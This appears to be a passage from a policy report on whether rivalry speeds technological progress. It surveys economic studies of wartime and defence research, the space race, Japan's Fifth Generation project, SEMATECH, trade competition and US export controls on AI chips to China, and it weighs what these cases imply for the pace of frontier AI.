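In his thesis, *International Relations and National Innovation* (2020), Brummer compared these threats with patents per person, giving more weight to patents that later inventors often cited, and controlled for domestic institutions. His main data run from 1974 to 2001, and he also tried counts of international crises and military disputes up to 2008. Countries that faced greater threats patented more, both in general and in weapons.

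A correlation like this doesn't show that threats cause innovation. Brummer concludes that threats, alliances and innovation influence one another. A country with a strong technology industry may alarm its neighbours, and a threatened country may join an alliance that brings it foreign technology, as South Korea and Taiwan did. His measure also leaves out how threatened people feel, which he leaves for later research. That omission matters in AI because people disagree about how hard China is racing.

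Patents per person are also a poor measure of worldwide innovation. South Korea could raise its rank by learning to make memory chips that Japan already made, without speeding up the development of any new kind of chip.

Companies may respond to danger in the opposite way. ASIS International's *How Geopolitical Risk Derails Innovation* summarises research that matched company patents with an index of geopolitical risk from the US Federal Reserve. When the index rose by 1%, the average company filed 0.18% fewer patents the next year. If the same relation holds for large changes, a doubling of the index would mean about 12% fewer patents. Filings fell especially in new, fast-changing technologies. A foreign threat could therefore increase research in fields funded by governments but reduce it in fields funded mainly by companies, such as AI.

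### Wartime contracts, defence research and the space race

Economists test whether public research causes innovation by looking for changes in funding that had little to do with an industry's commercial prospects. The largest such change in American history came with the Second World War. Before the war the US government had funded almost no research outside agriculture. From 1940 to 1945 it signed more than 2,200 research contracts with companies and universities, most of them through the new Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), at a cost of over $9 billion in 2022 prices. The researchers developed radar, found ways to mass-produce penicillin and did early work on the atomic bomb.

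*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) tracks patents by county and technology from 1930 to 1970. Before the war, places that later received many contracts from the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) had developed in the same way as other places. By 1970 the places with the most OSRD funding produced 40% to 50% more patents a year in the funded technologies than places with none. Middlesex County in Massachusetts, the centre of radar research, had ten times as many electronics patents in 1960 as before the war.

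The growth did not depend on further government money or on the companies that had held the contracts. Other companies moved in or started up nearby, much as they later did in Silicon Valley. American patents in the funded technologies also grew much faster than foreign ones after the war, which suggests that the growth did not come only from inventors moving between American counties. Part of this growth probably displaced work on other technologies, since American inventors as a whole turned towards electronics and communications.

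The OSRD's entire budget was just over 1% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026. The agency had such a large effect partly because there was little public research before it.

Defence research in peacetime also seems to increase private research spending. *The intellectual spoils of war?* (Van Reenen, Steinwender and Moretti, 2023) used data on industries in OECD countries and on French companies. Governments may favour industries that are already doing well, which would make public money look more effective than it is, so the paper relied on changes in defence research that could be predicted without knowing how each industry was doing. When government-funded research in an industry rose by 10%, companies increased their own research spending by 5% to 6%, and productivity rose as well. Companies in the same industry abroad also spent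 more, either because they learned from the research or because they feared falling behind.

Defence research looks less useful for the American economy as a whole. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied postwar decisions by Congress on the research budgets of five large agencies. They selected the changes that businesses were unlikely to have foreseen and tracked productivity for 15 years after each one. When civilian funding raised the government's accumulated research by 1%, business productivity eventually rose by about 0.2%, with the clearest gains after 8 to 15 years. They found little evidence of a lasting gain from defence research.

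Secrecy is one likely reason, because a company cannot build on results that the military has classified. Defence agencies also spend more on developing particular products and less on basic research. Fieldhouse and Mertens add that the gains may take longer than 15 years to appear. Companies spent more on research after an increase in the defence budget, but later cut that spending again. Government borrowing may also do some harm, since it tends to rise after unexpected defence spending, and companies then innovate less.

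In the space race, the United States used a civilian programme to compete with a military rival. Congress created NASA in 1958, the year after Sputnik, and in 1961 President Kennedy promised to land a man on the Moon within the decade. Kantor and Whalley (2023) report in *Moonshot* that NASA's budget rose from about $7 billion in 1961 to $51 billion in 1966, in 2021 prices. At its peak, the budget was over 0.7% of GDP. The same share of today's American economy would be more than $200 billion a year.

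NASA gave contracts to companies that were already good at the work, so their later growth could reflect their own strengths rather than NASA's spending. To address this problem, Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to identify the technologies a country needed to reach space. They searched American patents from before 1958 for those technologies to find the local industries that were likely to receive NASA money, then compared these industries with others over the period 1947 to 1992.

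In the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), the two economists report that the favoured industries grew by 35% to 50% in employment, output and capital but did not become much more productive. Neighbouring industries had no measurable gains, and each dollar of spending added about 30 cents of output. In the published paper, Kantor and Whalley (2025) call the economic effects "only modest". The paper covers manufacturing contractors but not research at universities or NASA's own centres. This may be why Fieldhouse and Mertens find high returns to civilian research even though NASA received most of the extra money in their data.

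Kantor said that the engineers had combined existing ideas and that the programme "just sped up the development of those ideas". That is disappointing for economic growth, but it is close to what supporters of an AI race want. Astronauts reached the Moon eight years after Kennedy's promise, probably much earlier than they would have without a Soviet rival. After the landing, the motive for spending weakened. NASA's share of the federal budget fell from 4.4% in 1966 to 1.9% in 1970.

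### The race for the fifth-generation computer

The closest precedent for today's competition in AI began in 1982, when Japan's industry ministry, MITI, which had helped the country's chipmakers catch up, started a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason from stored knowledge. Japanese manufacturers had taken the lead in memory chips the year before, and many people in the United States and Europe expected them to lead in computers next.

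The project was based on logic programming. A programmer writes facts and rules, such as "Ken is Aiko's father" and "a father's father is a grandfather", and the computer answers a question by searching for a proof. A search can follow many rules at once, so the Japanese researchers designed machines with many processors working in parallel. They wanted a prototype that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second, when a typical workstation of the time could make about 100,000.

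Other governments soon announced programmes of their own:

| Programme | Years | Budget | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982 to early 1990s | ¥57 billion (about $320 million) | Parallel computers that reason by logic | Five working machines and many trained researchers, but no commercial success |
| Strategic Computing Initiative, US | 1983–1993 | $1 billion | Machine intelligence for a driverless vehicle, a pilot's assistant and naval command | Progress in parallel computing and vehicle navigation, but no general machine intelligence |
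| Alvey, UK | 1984–1990 | About £350 million, including industry's share | Knowledge-based systems, software and chips | Closer work between companies and universities, with little effect on sales |
| ESPRIT, European Community | From 1984 | About 1.5 billion ECU in the first phase, half from industry | Joint research by European computer and electronics firms | Many joint projects, but European computer makers kept losing ground |

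The American and British programmes were direct responses to the Japanese project. European spending was only partly a response to Japan, because officials there were also worried about American companies such as IBM and had begun to plan joint research before the Japanese project started. The Pentagon alone spent about three times as much as Japan, whose project had an annual cost of less than 1% of what the country's electronics industry spent on research. Fear of a rival clearly raised public spending on AI, even though the rival's effort was fairly small.

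The money did not produce the promised AI, mainly because the method was wrong. Researchers had to write the knowledge into the computer by hand. This worked in narrow fields, such as choosing antibiotics for blood infections, but every exception needed another rule, and nobody could write enough rules to cover common sense. American researchers had favoured this approach before 1982, so Japan was not the reason they chose it. All the governments put much of their AI money into it and were disappointed at about the same time. The programmes therefore did not fail independently, as the calculation of how several centres improve the chance of success had assumed they would.

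The Japanese engineers also had trouble combining logic with parallel processors. An ordinary logic program that reaches a dead end goes back and tries another rule. Keeping track of every untried rule across hundreds of processors is difficult, so the project's languages made each processor commit to one rule and drop the others. That made the machines easier to program in parallel, but it gave up much of the automatic search that had led the researchers to choose logic.

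Meanwhile, ordinary computers improved faster than expected. Intel and its competitors sold processors in large numbers, which gave them the experience and money to develop a new generation every few years. The makers of specialized AI machines had few customers and fell behind on price and speed. By the early 1990s, a workstation from a company like Sun could do much of the same work for less money.

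The method that eventually succeeded was training neural networks, programs with adjustable parameters, on large amounts of data. Researchers knew the basic technique by 1986, and the American programme helped to pay for vans at Carnegie Mellon University, including one that a small neural network learned to steer. But the compute and data for much larger networks did not exist. If the price of computing halves every two years, a government that spends ten times as much as others gets only about seven years ahead of them. Neural networks first clearly beat other methods at recognising images in 2012, so even a tenfold budget in 1985 would have fallen far short.

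The disappointment also reduced funding for the field. The American defence research agency, DARPA, cut its spending on AI in the late 1980s, and MITI stopped funding large computer projects after the Fifth Generation ended. A race can therefore bring research forward for a few years and then make it harder to fund.

### SEMATECH

American chipmakers took on a much easier task. In 1987, a year after the agreement on chip prices with Japan, fourteen of them formed the research consortium SEMATECH in Texas. The US government paid about $100 million a year and the members roughly matched it. The members wanted to make existing kinds of chip with fewer defects, and soon put most of their effort into helping American suppliers build better equipment. Engineers could test an improvement on a production line and see within months whether it worked, which was impossible with a plan for machine intelligence.

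Irwin and Klenow compared the research spending of SEMATECH's members with that of American chip companies that had not joined. They reported in 1996 that membership had reduced the members' own research spending by about 9%, or some $300 million a year. By contrast, Van Reenen and his colleagues found that public money for defence research increased private spending.

The members may have made just as much progress while spending less. If two companies each plan to spend $10 million testing the same machine, sharing one test halves their combined spending and still gives both the result. Irwin and Klenow thought less duplication was a likely explanation for the lower spending, though they could not tell from their data how much useful knowledge the members gained. The companies kept the consortium going after federal funding ended in the mid-1990s, so they presumably thought it was worth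 the money and might have paid for it without the earlier subsidy.

American companies regained the largest share of the world chip market in the early 1990s. SEMATECH may have helped, but Intel's success with processors, South Korean competition in memory and Japan's economic crisis probably mattered more.

Rivalry with Japan led competing American chipmakers to cooperate through SEMATECH. Their research spending fell, but they may have learned just as much. A forecast of AI could therefore be wrong if it treats research budgets as a measure of progress.

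### How competition affects companies

Companies also compete without help from governments. In 2005 Philippe Aghion and four co-authors argued in *Competition and Innovation* that innovation rises and then falls as competition grows, forming an upside-down U on a graph.

Their theory starts with industries of two companies, where the two are either level or one step apart. A leader earns a profit of π and a follower earns nothing. Two level companies earn (1 − c)π each, where c measures the strength of competition. At c = 0.5 they avoid a price war and each earn half a leader's profit, and at c = 1 they undercut each other until neither earns anything.

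A company's reason to innovate is the difference between what it would earn with the innovation and what it earns now. In a simple version of the model, that difference is also the yearly chance of success that the company chooses to pay for:

Level company: π − (1 − c)π = cπ

Follower: (1 − c)π − 0 = (1 − c)π

Stronger competition gives companies that are level with their rivals more reason to get ahead, because they earn little while they are level. Followers have less reason to catch up, because doing so would only put them in a price war. The leader does no research, because the model assumes that no company can get more than one step ahead.

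The table shows what happens in the long run if π is 0.10 and a follower also has an 8% chance each year of catching up by copying. These two numbers are only an example.

| Competition (c) | Level company's chance of moving ahead | Follower's chance of catching up | Industries with level companies | New advances a year per 100 industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 13% | 57% | 5.7 |
| 0.75 | 7.5% | 10.5% | 41% | 6.2 |
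| 1 | 10% | 8% | 29% | 5.7 |

Innovation is most frequent when competition is moderate. When competition is very strong, companies that are level with their rivals try hard to innovate, but there are few of them because most followers have stopped trying to catch up. If followers could not copy leaders, the strongest competition would eventually end progress in the model, because every industry would have a leader with no reason to continue and a follower with nothing to gain from catching up.

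Aghion and his colleagues found the inverted U in data on British companies from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by citation-weighted patents and took low profit margins as a sign of strong competition. Data from other countries fit the pattern less well. In 2013, Aamir Hashmi repeated the analysis for American companies and found a mildly negative relation between competition and innovation, which could mean that most American industries were already past the level of competition at which innovation peaks.

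The assumption about leaders is the hardest to accept for AI. OpenAI and Google keep investing when they are ahead, partly because a leader can fall behind within months and partly because they expect much larger profits from better models. The effect on followers is more plausible, since a developer that expects only a price war may decide that catching up isn't worth it.

### Imports from China

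Nicholas Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen used China's entry into world trade to study how companies respond to foreign competition. Their study covered companies in twelve European countries from 1996 to 2007. They paid special attention to textiles and clothing because Europe ended its limits on Chinese products after China joined the WTO, for reasons unrelated to any European company's technology. Companies that faced more Chinese competition filed more patents, bought more computers and became more productive. Workers also moved to the more advanced companies. Together these changes explained about 14% of the improvement in European technology from 2000 to 2007.

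The three economists suggest that cheap imports can lower the cost of innovation. A clothing company, for example, has experienced designers and engineers whose skills it cannot easily sell or replace. While its old products make money, moving these people to other work means giving up profit. Once Chinese companies sell the same products for less, the company loses little by having them develop something new.

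In 2020, by contrast, David Autor and four co-authors found that Chinese competition had reduced innovation in the United States. They matched American patents with the companies that owned them and compared industries with more and less Chinese competition. Companies in the more exposed industries lost sales and profits, spent less on research and filed fewer patents. Companies that had already been less profitable cut back the most.

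Both results could be correct. If European companies faced less competition before China arrived, the inverted U predicts that more competition would help them and hurt the Americans. The two studies also looked at different industries and handled them differently. Autor and his colleagues adjusted for the rapid growth in computer patents, which had other causes, and for the decline in patenting by chemical companies, which faced few Chinese imports. Without that adjustment, the harm from imports was hard to see. In 2021 Douglas Campbell and Karsten Mau re-examined the European data and found that the increase in patents depended heavily on how one counts them and adjusts for trends over time. The American result is therefore somewhat more secure, at least for patents.

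Neither study examined competition much like that in AI. Most of the imports were cheap versions of established products, and Bloom and his colleagues found no significant effect on innovation when the imports came from rich countries. Cheap Chinese open-weight models are more like the imports in these studies. Besides taking revenue from American developers, they could push those developers to build capabilities the cheaper models lack.

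### American tariffs and Chinese patents

By contrast, Chinese companies lost customers in the trade war that began in 2018. *Market Contraction and Innovation Divergence* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared about 2,700 companies on Chinese stock exchanges in 2014–2017 and 2018–2021. The study calculated how much the new American tariffs affected each company from the products that company had sold to the United States before the war.

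After a tariff increase of 10 percentage points, a company filed 10.9% fewer patent applications than it otherwise would have. Research spending fell by 9.5%, though this estimate is much less certain. These results support ITIF's assumption that chip companies cut research when they lose foreign sales, at least for companies that cannot find other buyers.

Tariffs slowed the growth of Chinese patenting but did not reverse it. Exporting companies filed an average of 23 patents a year before the trade war and 32 during it, while companies that did not export went from 14 to 24. The average company faced a tariff increase of only about 6 percentage points, which implies that it filed 6% to 7% fewer patents than it otherwise would have.

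Exposed companies also changed what they researched. Ma and colleagues compared the technical words in patent summaries and found that these companies moved away from American technology, especially the most recent American patents. DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, put less work into hobby drones for American buyers and more into farm drones for customers in Asia, Latin America and Europe.

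This could speed up or slow down technological progress. Chinese companies that stop following American research may try methods that Americans have missed. But the less productive companies moved away from American research the most, and Ma and colleagues think they did so because imitating American products had become less rewarding. Some may have been giving up on the most advanced technology.

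Chinese AI developers are less exposed to this problem because they earn much of their money at home, and tariffs do not apply to a model that people download. Makers of robots and other machines that use AI do depend on exports, so tariffs are more likely to slow the use of AI in products than the training of frontier models.

### What carries over to AI

Fear of a rival raised public spending after Sputnik and again after the Japanese announcement of 1982, so there is good reason to expect it to raise public spending on AI. These cases are a poor guide to how much faster AI will advance as a result. If the figures from Van Reenen and his colleagues applied to AI, doubling the Pentagon's small AI budget would lead companies to increase their research spending by 40% to 50%. That would be an increase of tens of billions of dollars or more, which is implausible. The figures come from industries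 in which governments paid for a much larger share of research.

Fieldhouse and Mertens found that gains from public research came mostly after 8 to 15 years. If the first transformative AI arrives within a decade, basic research that governments fund today because of rivalry with China may come too late to affect it. Orders, permits and electricity can help a developer within a year or two, so rivalry is more likely to speed up AI through them.

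Whether competition speeds up AI depends on how much people still have to discover. In 1961 engineers knew roughly how to reach the Moon, and money and urgency got them there sooner. When Japan launched its Fifth Generation computer project in 1982, nobody knew how to make a computer understand ordinary life, and extra money mostly paid for more work on a method that failed. AI developers today are in a better position than the researchers of the 1980s, because their models have kept improving as they added compute. If scaling up current methods is enough to produce transformative AI, the space race is the better precedent, and competition between the United States and China could bring it forward by years. But if an important idea is still missing, the two countries could spend far more than Japan and its rivals did and still have to wait for someone to find it.

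## Whether export controls slow the country they target

In the space race and the race for the fifth-generation computer, governments competed mainly by spending more on their own research. The United States now also tries to slow China by restricting what it can buy. Such a restriction can hurt a company without reducing its research, and it can slow a country without delaying the first transformative AI.

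### American controls from 2019 to 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which technologies need an export licence. At first it acted mainly against individual organisations. It put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, and a year later extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American equipment, which cut Huawei off from TSMC. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) counts 411 new Chinese entries on the list from 2018 to 2022, including some universities and individuals.

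In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence for selling any buyer in China the fastest AI processors or the equipment for making advanced chips. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended these rules to the slower processors that Nvidia had since designed for Chinese customers. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

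The Biden administration's last large measure was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It required a licence for advanced processors sent almost anywhere, capped sales to many countries and exempted 18 close partners (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its controls on direct sales to China. Its previous policy was to presume refusal of licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar processors, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with a decision on each application. A company can send China at most half as many of a given processor as it ships to customers in the United States, and it has to show that the order will not take foundry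 capacity away from American buyers. Probably few of these chips have reached China, since Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, still described Nvidia in November as having lost the Chinese market.

### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could get around the controls on sales by renting Nvidia processors in other countries, most often Malaysia. BIS released a rule against this on 16 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced processors to any foreign data centre that gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

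Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The aggregate limit of 12 million applies to the combined TPP of all the chips, which makes it equivalent to about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. That is a tiny share of the roughly 3 million H100-equivalents that earlier estimates imply for China. Data centres that pool their capacity count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by spreading the work over several sites.

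The rule also applies to chips already installed. Operators that serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or stop. Suppliers have to ask who owns a data centre's customers, and BIS treats a refusal to answer as a sign that the supplier needs a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt. The exemption may be hard to police, because Alibaba and ByteDance run such systems and also train advanced AI models.

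The rule also requires a licence for advanced processors sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments, which gives them an advantage over other buyers there.

The rule took effect on 19 November and was still in force on 1 December, when Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) described it. BIS is taking comments until January and could still change the rule. The rule's effect also depends heavily on how many licences BIS grants, since it will decide each application separately. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists several bills in Congress that would tighten the controls, including the Remote Access Security Act and the Chip Security Act.

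### Four studies of Chinese companies

Economists have studied how earlier export controls affected Chinese companies. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined a 2007 rule on goods with both civilian and military uses. Hayakawa and Yang studied the Entity List, as did the World Bank working paper *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) and *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026). All four studies compared companies affected by a control with similar companies that were not.

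| Study | Control | Effect on research | Effect on business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 rule on military and civilian goods; data for 2000–2013 | R&D spending +49.1%, patent applications +41.3% | Sales −3.4% |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List; companies added in 2013–2019 | Patent applications −9.9%, or −14.0% after adjusting for quality | Not measured |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List; data for 2015–2022 | No significant change in R&D spending | Assets about −6%, government subsidies about +23% |
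| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List; data for 2012–2024 | Not measured | Revenue −58%, employment −33%, assets −36% |

The 2007 rule allows an unusually good comparison. BIS first planned to control 77 types of product and then dropped 18 of them. Liu and colleagues could therefore compare companies that had imported any of the remaining 59 with companies that had imported only the dropped ones:

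Research in a given year = β × (1 for an importer of controlled products from 2007 on, otherwise 0) + company effect + effect of the county in that year + adjustment for the company's earlier growth and research

After 2007, the companies that lost access to controlled US goods imported 89.5% less of them from the United States and 55.4% less from the world as a whole, so other foreign suppliers replaced only part of the loss. The companies' patent applications rose, both in the controlled technologies and in others.

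Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods also did more research. Their related patent applications rose by 361%, though from a very low level. The increase was 0.07 applications per supplier a year, or from about two to about nine a year for every 100 suppliers.

BIS chose the 18 dropped products based on how useful each was to the military and whether other countries sold it. Companies that used the more sensitive products might therefore have received more Chinese state support for research even without the rule, though most of the increase came from private companies. The evidence is stronger for more patents than for more R&D spending, because when Liu and colleagues matched companies by size, growth and earlier research, patents still rose clearly but the rise in spending was no longer statistically significant.

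Cao and colleagues matched companies on the Entity List with others that had a similar history of patents. Patenting fell only among listed companies that had worked with American inventors before, and their later patents had fewer American co-inventors. Some listed companies without American partners may have patented more. Patenting also fell less at companies with the largest stocks of valuable patents.

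The sanctions also affected companies that were not on the list. American companies that had worked with Chinese inventors patented less after the United States sanctioned companies in their field. In China, companies in fields that supplied knowledge to the sanctioned ones patented slightly more, similar to what Liu and colleagues found among suppliers.

Hayakawa and Yang questioned earlier studies in which sanctioned companies appeared to do more research. Several of those studies measured R&D as a share of assets. If a company keeps its R&D at 5 while its assets fall from 100 to 94, that share rises from 5% to 5.3%. Government subsidies may have helped companies maintain their spending. These subsidies rose mainly at companies whose suppliers could expect BIS to refuse a licence. Companies whose suppliers had a better chance of a licence stockpiled supplies.

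The results cover only the first year or two after a company joined the list, and only companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges. That leaves out Huawei, the most important target, which is not publicly traded. Huawei raised its R&D spending from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022.

Albertson and colleagues found much larger losses, probably because they followed companies for longer and included private ones. The sanctioned companies shrank, but their solvency did not change significantly. Some may have set up new companies, which the data do not show, to carry on part of their business. If so, their customers and employees moved elsewhere in China, and the country lost less than the figures suggest.

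### Why the results differ

The 2007 rule covered products, whereas the Entity List covers organisations. When no one in China can import a product, a Chinese company that learns to make it already has customers, so companies have more reason to do the research. A company on the Entity List loses access to most American technology and often its American partners, while its Chinese competitors can keep both and may take its customers.

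Companies also find it easier to respond when they can make a substitute. BIS's 2007 controls covered many kinds of electrical equipment and machinery, but Chinese companies could still work with American engineers and buy most other foreign technology. By 2019 relations were worse, and the controls covered more of what a company would need to replace a lost product. Like the 2007 rule, the controls on AI processors give Chinese chipmakers a protected market, but they also keep those chipmakers from getting the best equipment and memory, which makes a substitute much harder to produce.

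Patent counts can also be a misleading measure of technological progress. A company that expects to lose its foreign customers has less reason to apply for patents abroad, even if its research continues. A company can also file many patents and still be unable to make a competitive product, and a chip factory can double its yield without patenting anything.

Studies that compare companies within China cannot show whether China as a whole slowed. If the trade war increased research equally at Chinese companies that the United States had sanctioned and those it had not, the difference between the two groups would be zero. Hayakawa and Yang mention this as a possible explanation of their result. None of the four studies measures how the controls on AI processors affected AI developers, so the best evidence on AI comes from the chips and models themselves.

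### Chinese AI processors

Huawei is China's main designer of AI processors. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, writes that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950PR, is still behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

Huawei also makes far fewer chips. Feith cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 processors in 2026. American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million, so Huawei's output would be about 1% to 2% of theirs. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's. Both are forecasts, and the Institute for Progress supports strict chip controls, but in both, Chinese production is very small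 by comparison.

Epoch AI expects the share to fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. The share could fall even as Huawei makes more chips each year, because Nvidia's output is growing so quickly. China makes little high-bandwidth memory, so a Chinese foundry that made more processors would still have to find memory for them.

The controls may help Chinese chipmakers in the long run. If Chinese developers cannot buy from Nvidia, Chinese foundries get more orders and therefore more experience. Before the controls, developers had little reason to accept an inferior processor and rewrite their software for it. Singh, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027. Other large Chinese companies still depend on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its processors.

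DeepSeek's plan would test Huawei's chips. If the company trains a competitive model on them, other developers will have a reason to use them too, and their orders would pay for better chips and software. But success would not solve the shortage, since one company can get enough chips for a large model while the rest of the industry goes without.

Chinese developers have said they need more chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Companies are less open about the hardware they do have, especially if they got it illegally. Singh reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell processors, which the United States bars Nvidia from selling to China. DePue's claim, made in a post on X,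 is weaker evidence than a court case or a company's own records.

### Rented and smuggled compute

China has much more compute than its own factories could supply. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies have access to about an eighth of the world's total, or 2.5 million H100-equivalents out of 20 million. The companies bought some of this legally, either before the controls or under licence, and much of the rest is rented or smuggled.

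The Institute for Progress estimated in October that Chinese companies rented 24% of their AI compute abroad and got another 22% from smuggled chips, according to *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Singh adds that rented compute could have reached a third of the total by the end of 2027 without the new rule. King (2026) argued in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding over 60% to China's compute. A 60% increase would make rented capacity about 38% of the total (60 ÷ 160).

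Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in indictments and press investigations by the end of 2025. That is about a quarter of what China had acquired legally or made itself, which implies a total of around 1.2 million from those two sources. After allowing for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI estimated a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000. Smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's compute at the median, about a fifth at the low end and more than half at the high end.

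The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had earlier estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Trade statistics also point to a large illegal trade. Epoch AI noted that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

BIS has had few people to prevent this. It had eight export control officers abroad in 2025 and expects to have 20 by the end of 2026. One of them visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia in December 2025 to check a company's servers. An indictment alleges that the company showed the officer dummy servers with stickers taken from the real ones, and that it had sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China.

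If the new rule stopped all renting abroad and nothing replaced it, China would keep 76% of its compute. If that amount then doubled every seven months, as the world's total does, China would make up the loss in about three months. If BIS also stopped all smuggling, China would keep 54% and need about six months.

The lasting effect of export controls depends on how fast China's compute grows relative to the world's. If the world's compute doubled every seven months but China's doubled only every twelve, China's share would fall from an eighth to less than 5% in two years. China's growth could be that slow if its developers had to rely on Huawei's chips. Better enforcement would therefore matter more with each year that Chinese factories remained far behind.

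The rule could also increase smuggling. Industry officials told the Wall Street Journal that some small operators with only Chinese customers might find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China. Because BIS can license exceptions, the figures above are upper limits on the rule's likely near-term effect.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers in the United States and China put the American lead in AI models at roughly six months, according to the Wall Street Journal report. The difference in compute would suggest a longer lead, because the United States has about six times as much compute as China, and the world's compute takes about 18 months to grow sixfold.

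The two gaps measure different things. American compute belongs to many companies, most of which do not train frontier models, and much of it serves customers. A Chinese developer that concentrates its chips on one training run may be closer to its American competitors than the national totals suggest. As Chan told Congress, Chinese developers have also become good at getting results from little compute because they had to.

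Followers also have an easier task than leaders, because they already know which methods work. Some rely on distillation from American models. A later report from the same Washington centre, CNAS (2026), argues that Chinese developers make lasting gains by distilling each new generation of American models. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House's science office accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. With distillation, a follower can stay only a few months behind the leader for years, even if it would be much further behind on its own.

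The six-month gap is therefore weak evidence of whether the controls work. Critics can point out that four years of restrictions on AI processors have not produced a large lead. Supporters can reply that smuggling, renting and distillation all reduced the gap, and that without controls Chinese developers might have caught up. No one can observe what Chinese developers would have done with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips, but they would almost certainly have bought many more, since they went to such trouble and expense to get them illegally.

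A shortage of compute should also have effects that a ranking of the best models does not show. A developer with few chips can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers, or has to serve them more slowly. The shortage would matter more if AI systems took over much of the work of AI research, because a company's compute would then limit how many of these systems it could run. The present gap could then widen quickly, even if controls have made little visible difference so far.

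### Slower progress in China and the world frontier

Export controls have probably slowed Chinese AI, based on the evidence on compute, though by an unknown amount. They may not have delayed the first transformative AI, because other companies can use the processors that Chinese companies can no longer get.

This is already happening in Southeast Asia, where much of the industry built data centres for Chinese customers. Aolani, a Singapore company with about $2.5 billion of hardware at the start of 2026, rents compute to ByteDance and probably now needs a licence to continue. It wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its customers by mid-2027. James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, said only American firms had enough demand to replace the Chinese ones.

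The gain for American developers would be small. If Chinese companies rent 600,000 H100-equivalents (24% of 2.5 million), adding all of them to the American total of about 15 million would increase it by 4%, which normal growth provides in less than two weeks. Moving these chips could therefore set China back by about three months of growth while bringing the American frontier forward by days.

The controls could also slow progress at the frontier in other ways. American developers learn from Chinese open-weight models and published methods, and would learn less if Chinese developers had less compute for experiments. Cao and colleagues found that some American companies patented less when sanctions affected their Chinese partners, so both sides can lose knowledge. American chip companies also lose sales, although this has not visibly reduced their research during the AI boom. No estimate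 of these losses for AI allows a comparison with the extra compute.

The balance may change if China builds its own supply of advanced chips. Its factories would then add to world production, and some of that capacity would exist only because of the controls. Huawei's production is less than 4% of Nvidia's, which is still too small to matter much for the world frontier. Its growth also depends on equipment from other economies, which the United States does not control alone.

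Export controls could delay the first transformative AI most directly if a Chinese developer would otherwise have built it first. A Chinese developer is unlikely to be first if progress continues to depend on large training runs, because American developers now lead in models and, by a much larger margin, in compute. It would be more likely if transformative AI required an idea that a small laboratory could test, but then a chip shortage would be less of an obstacle.

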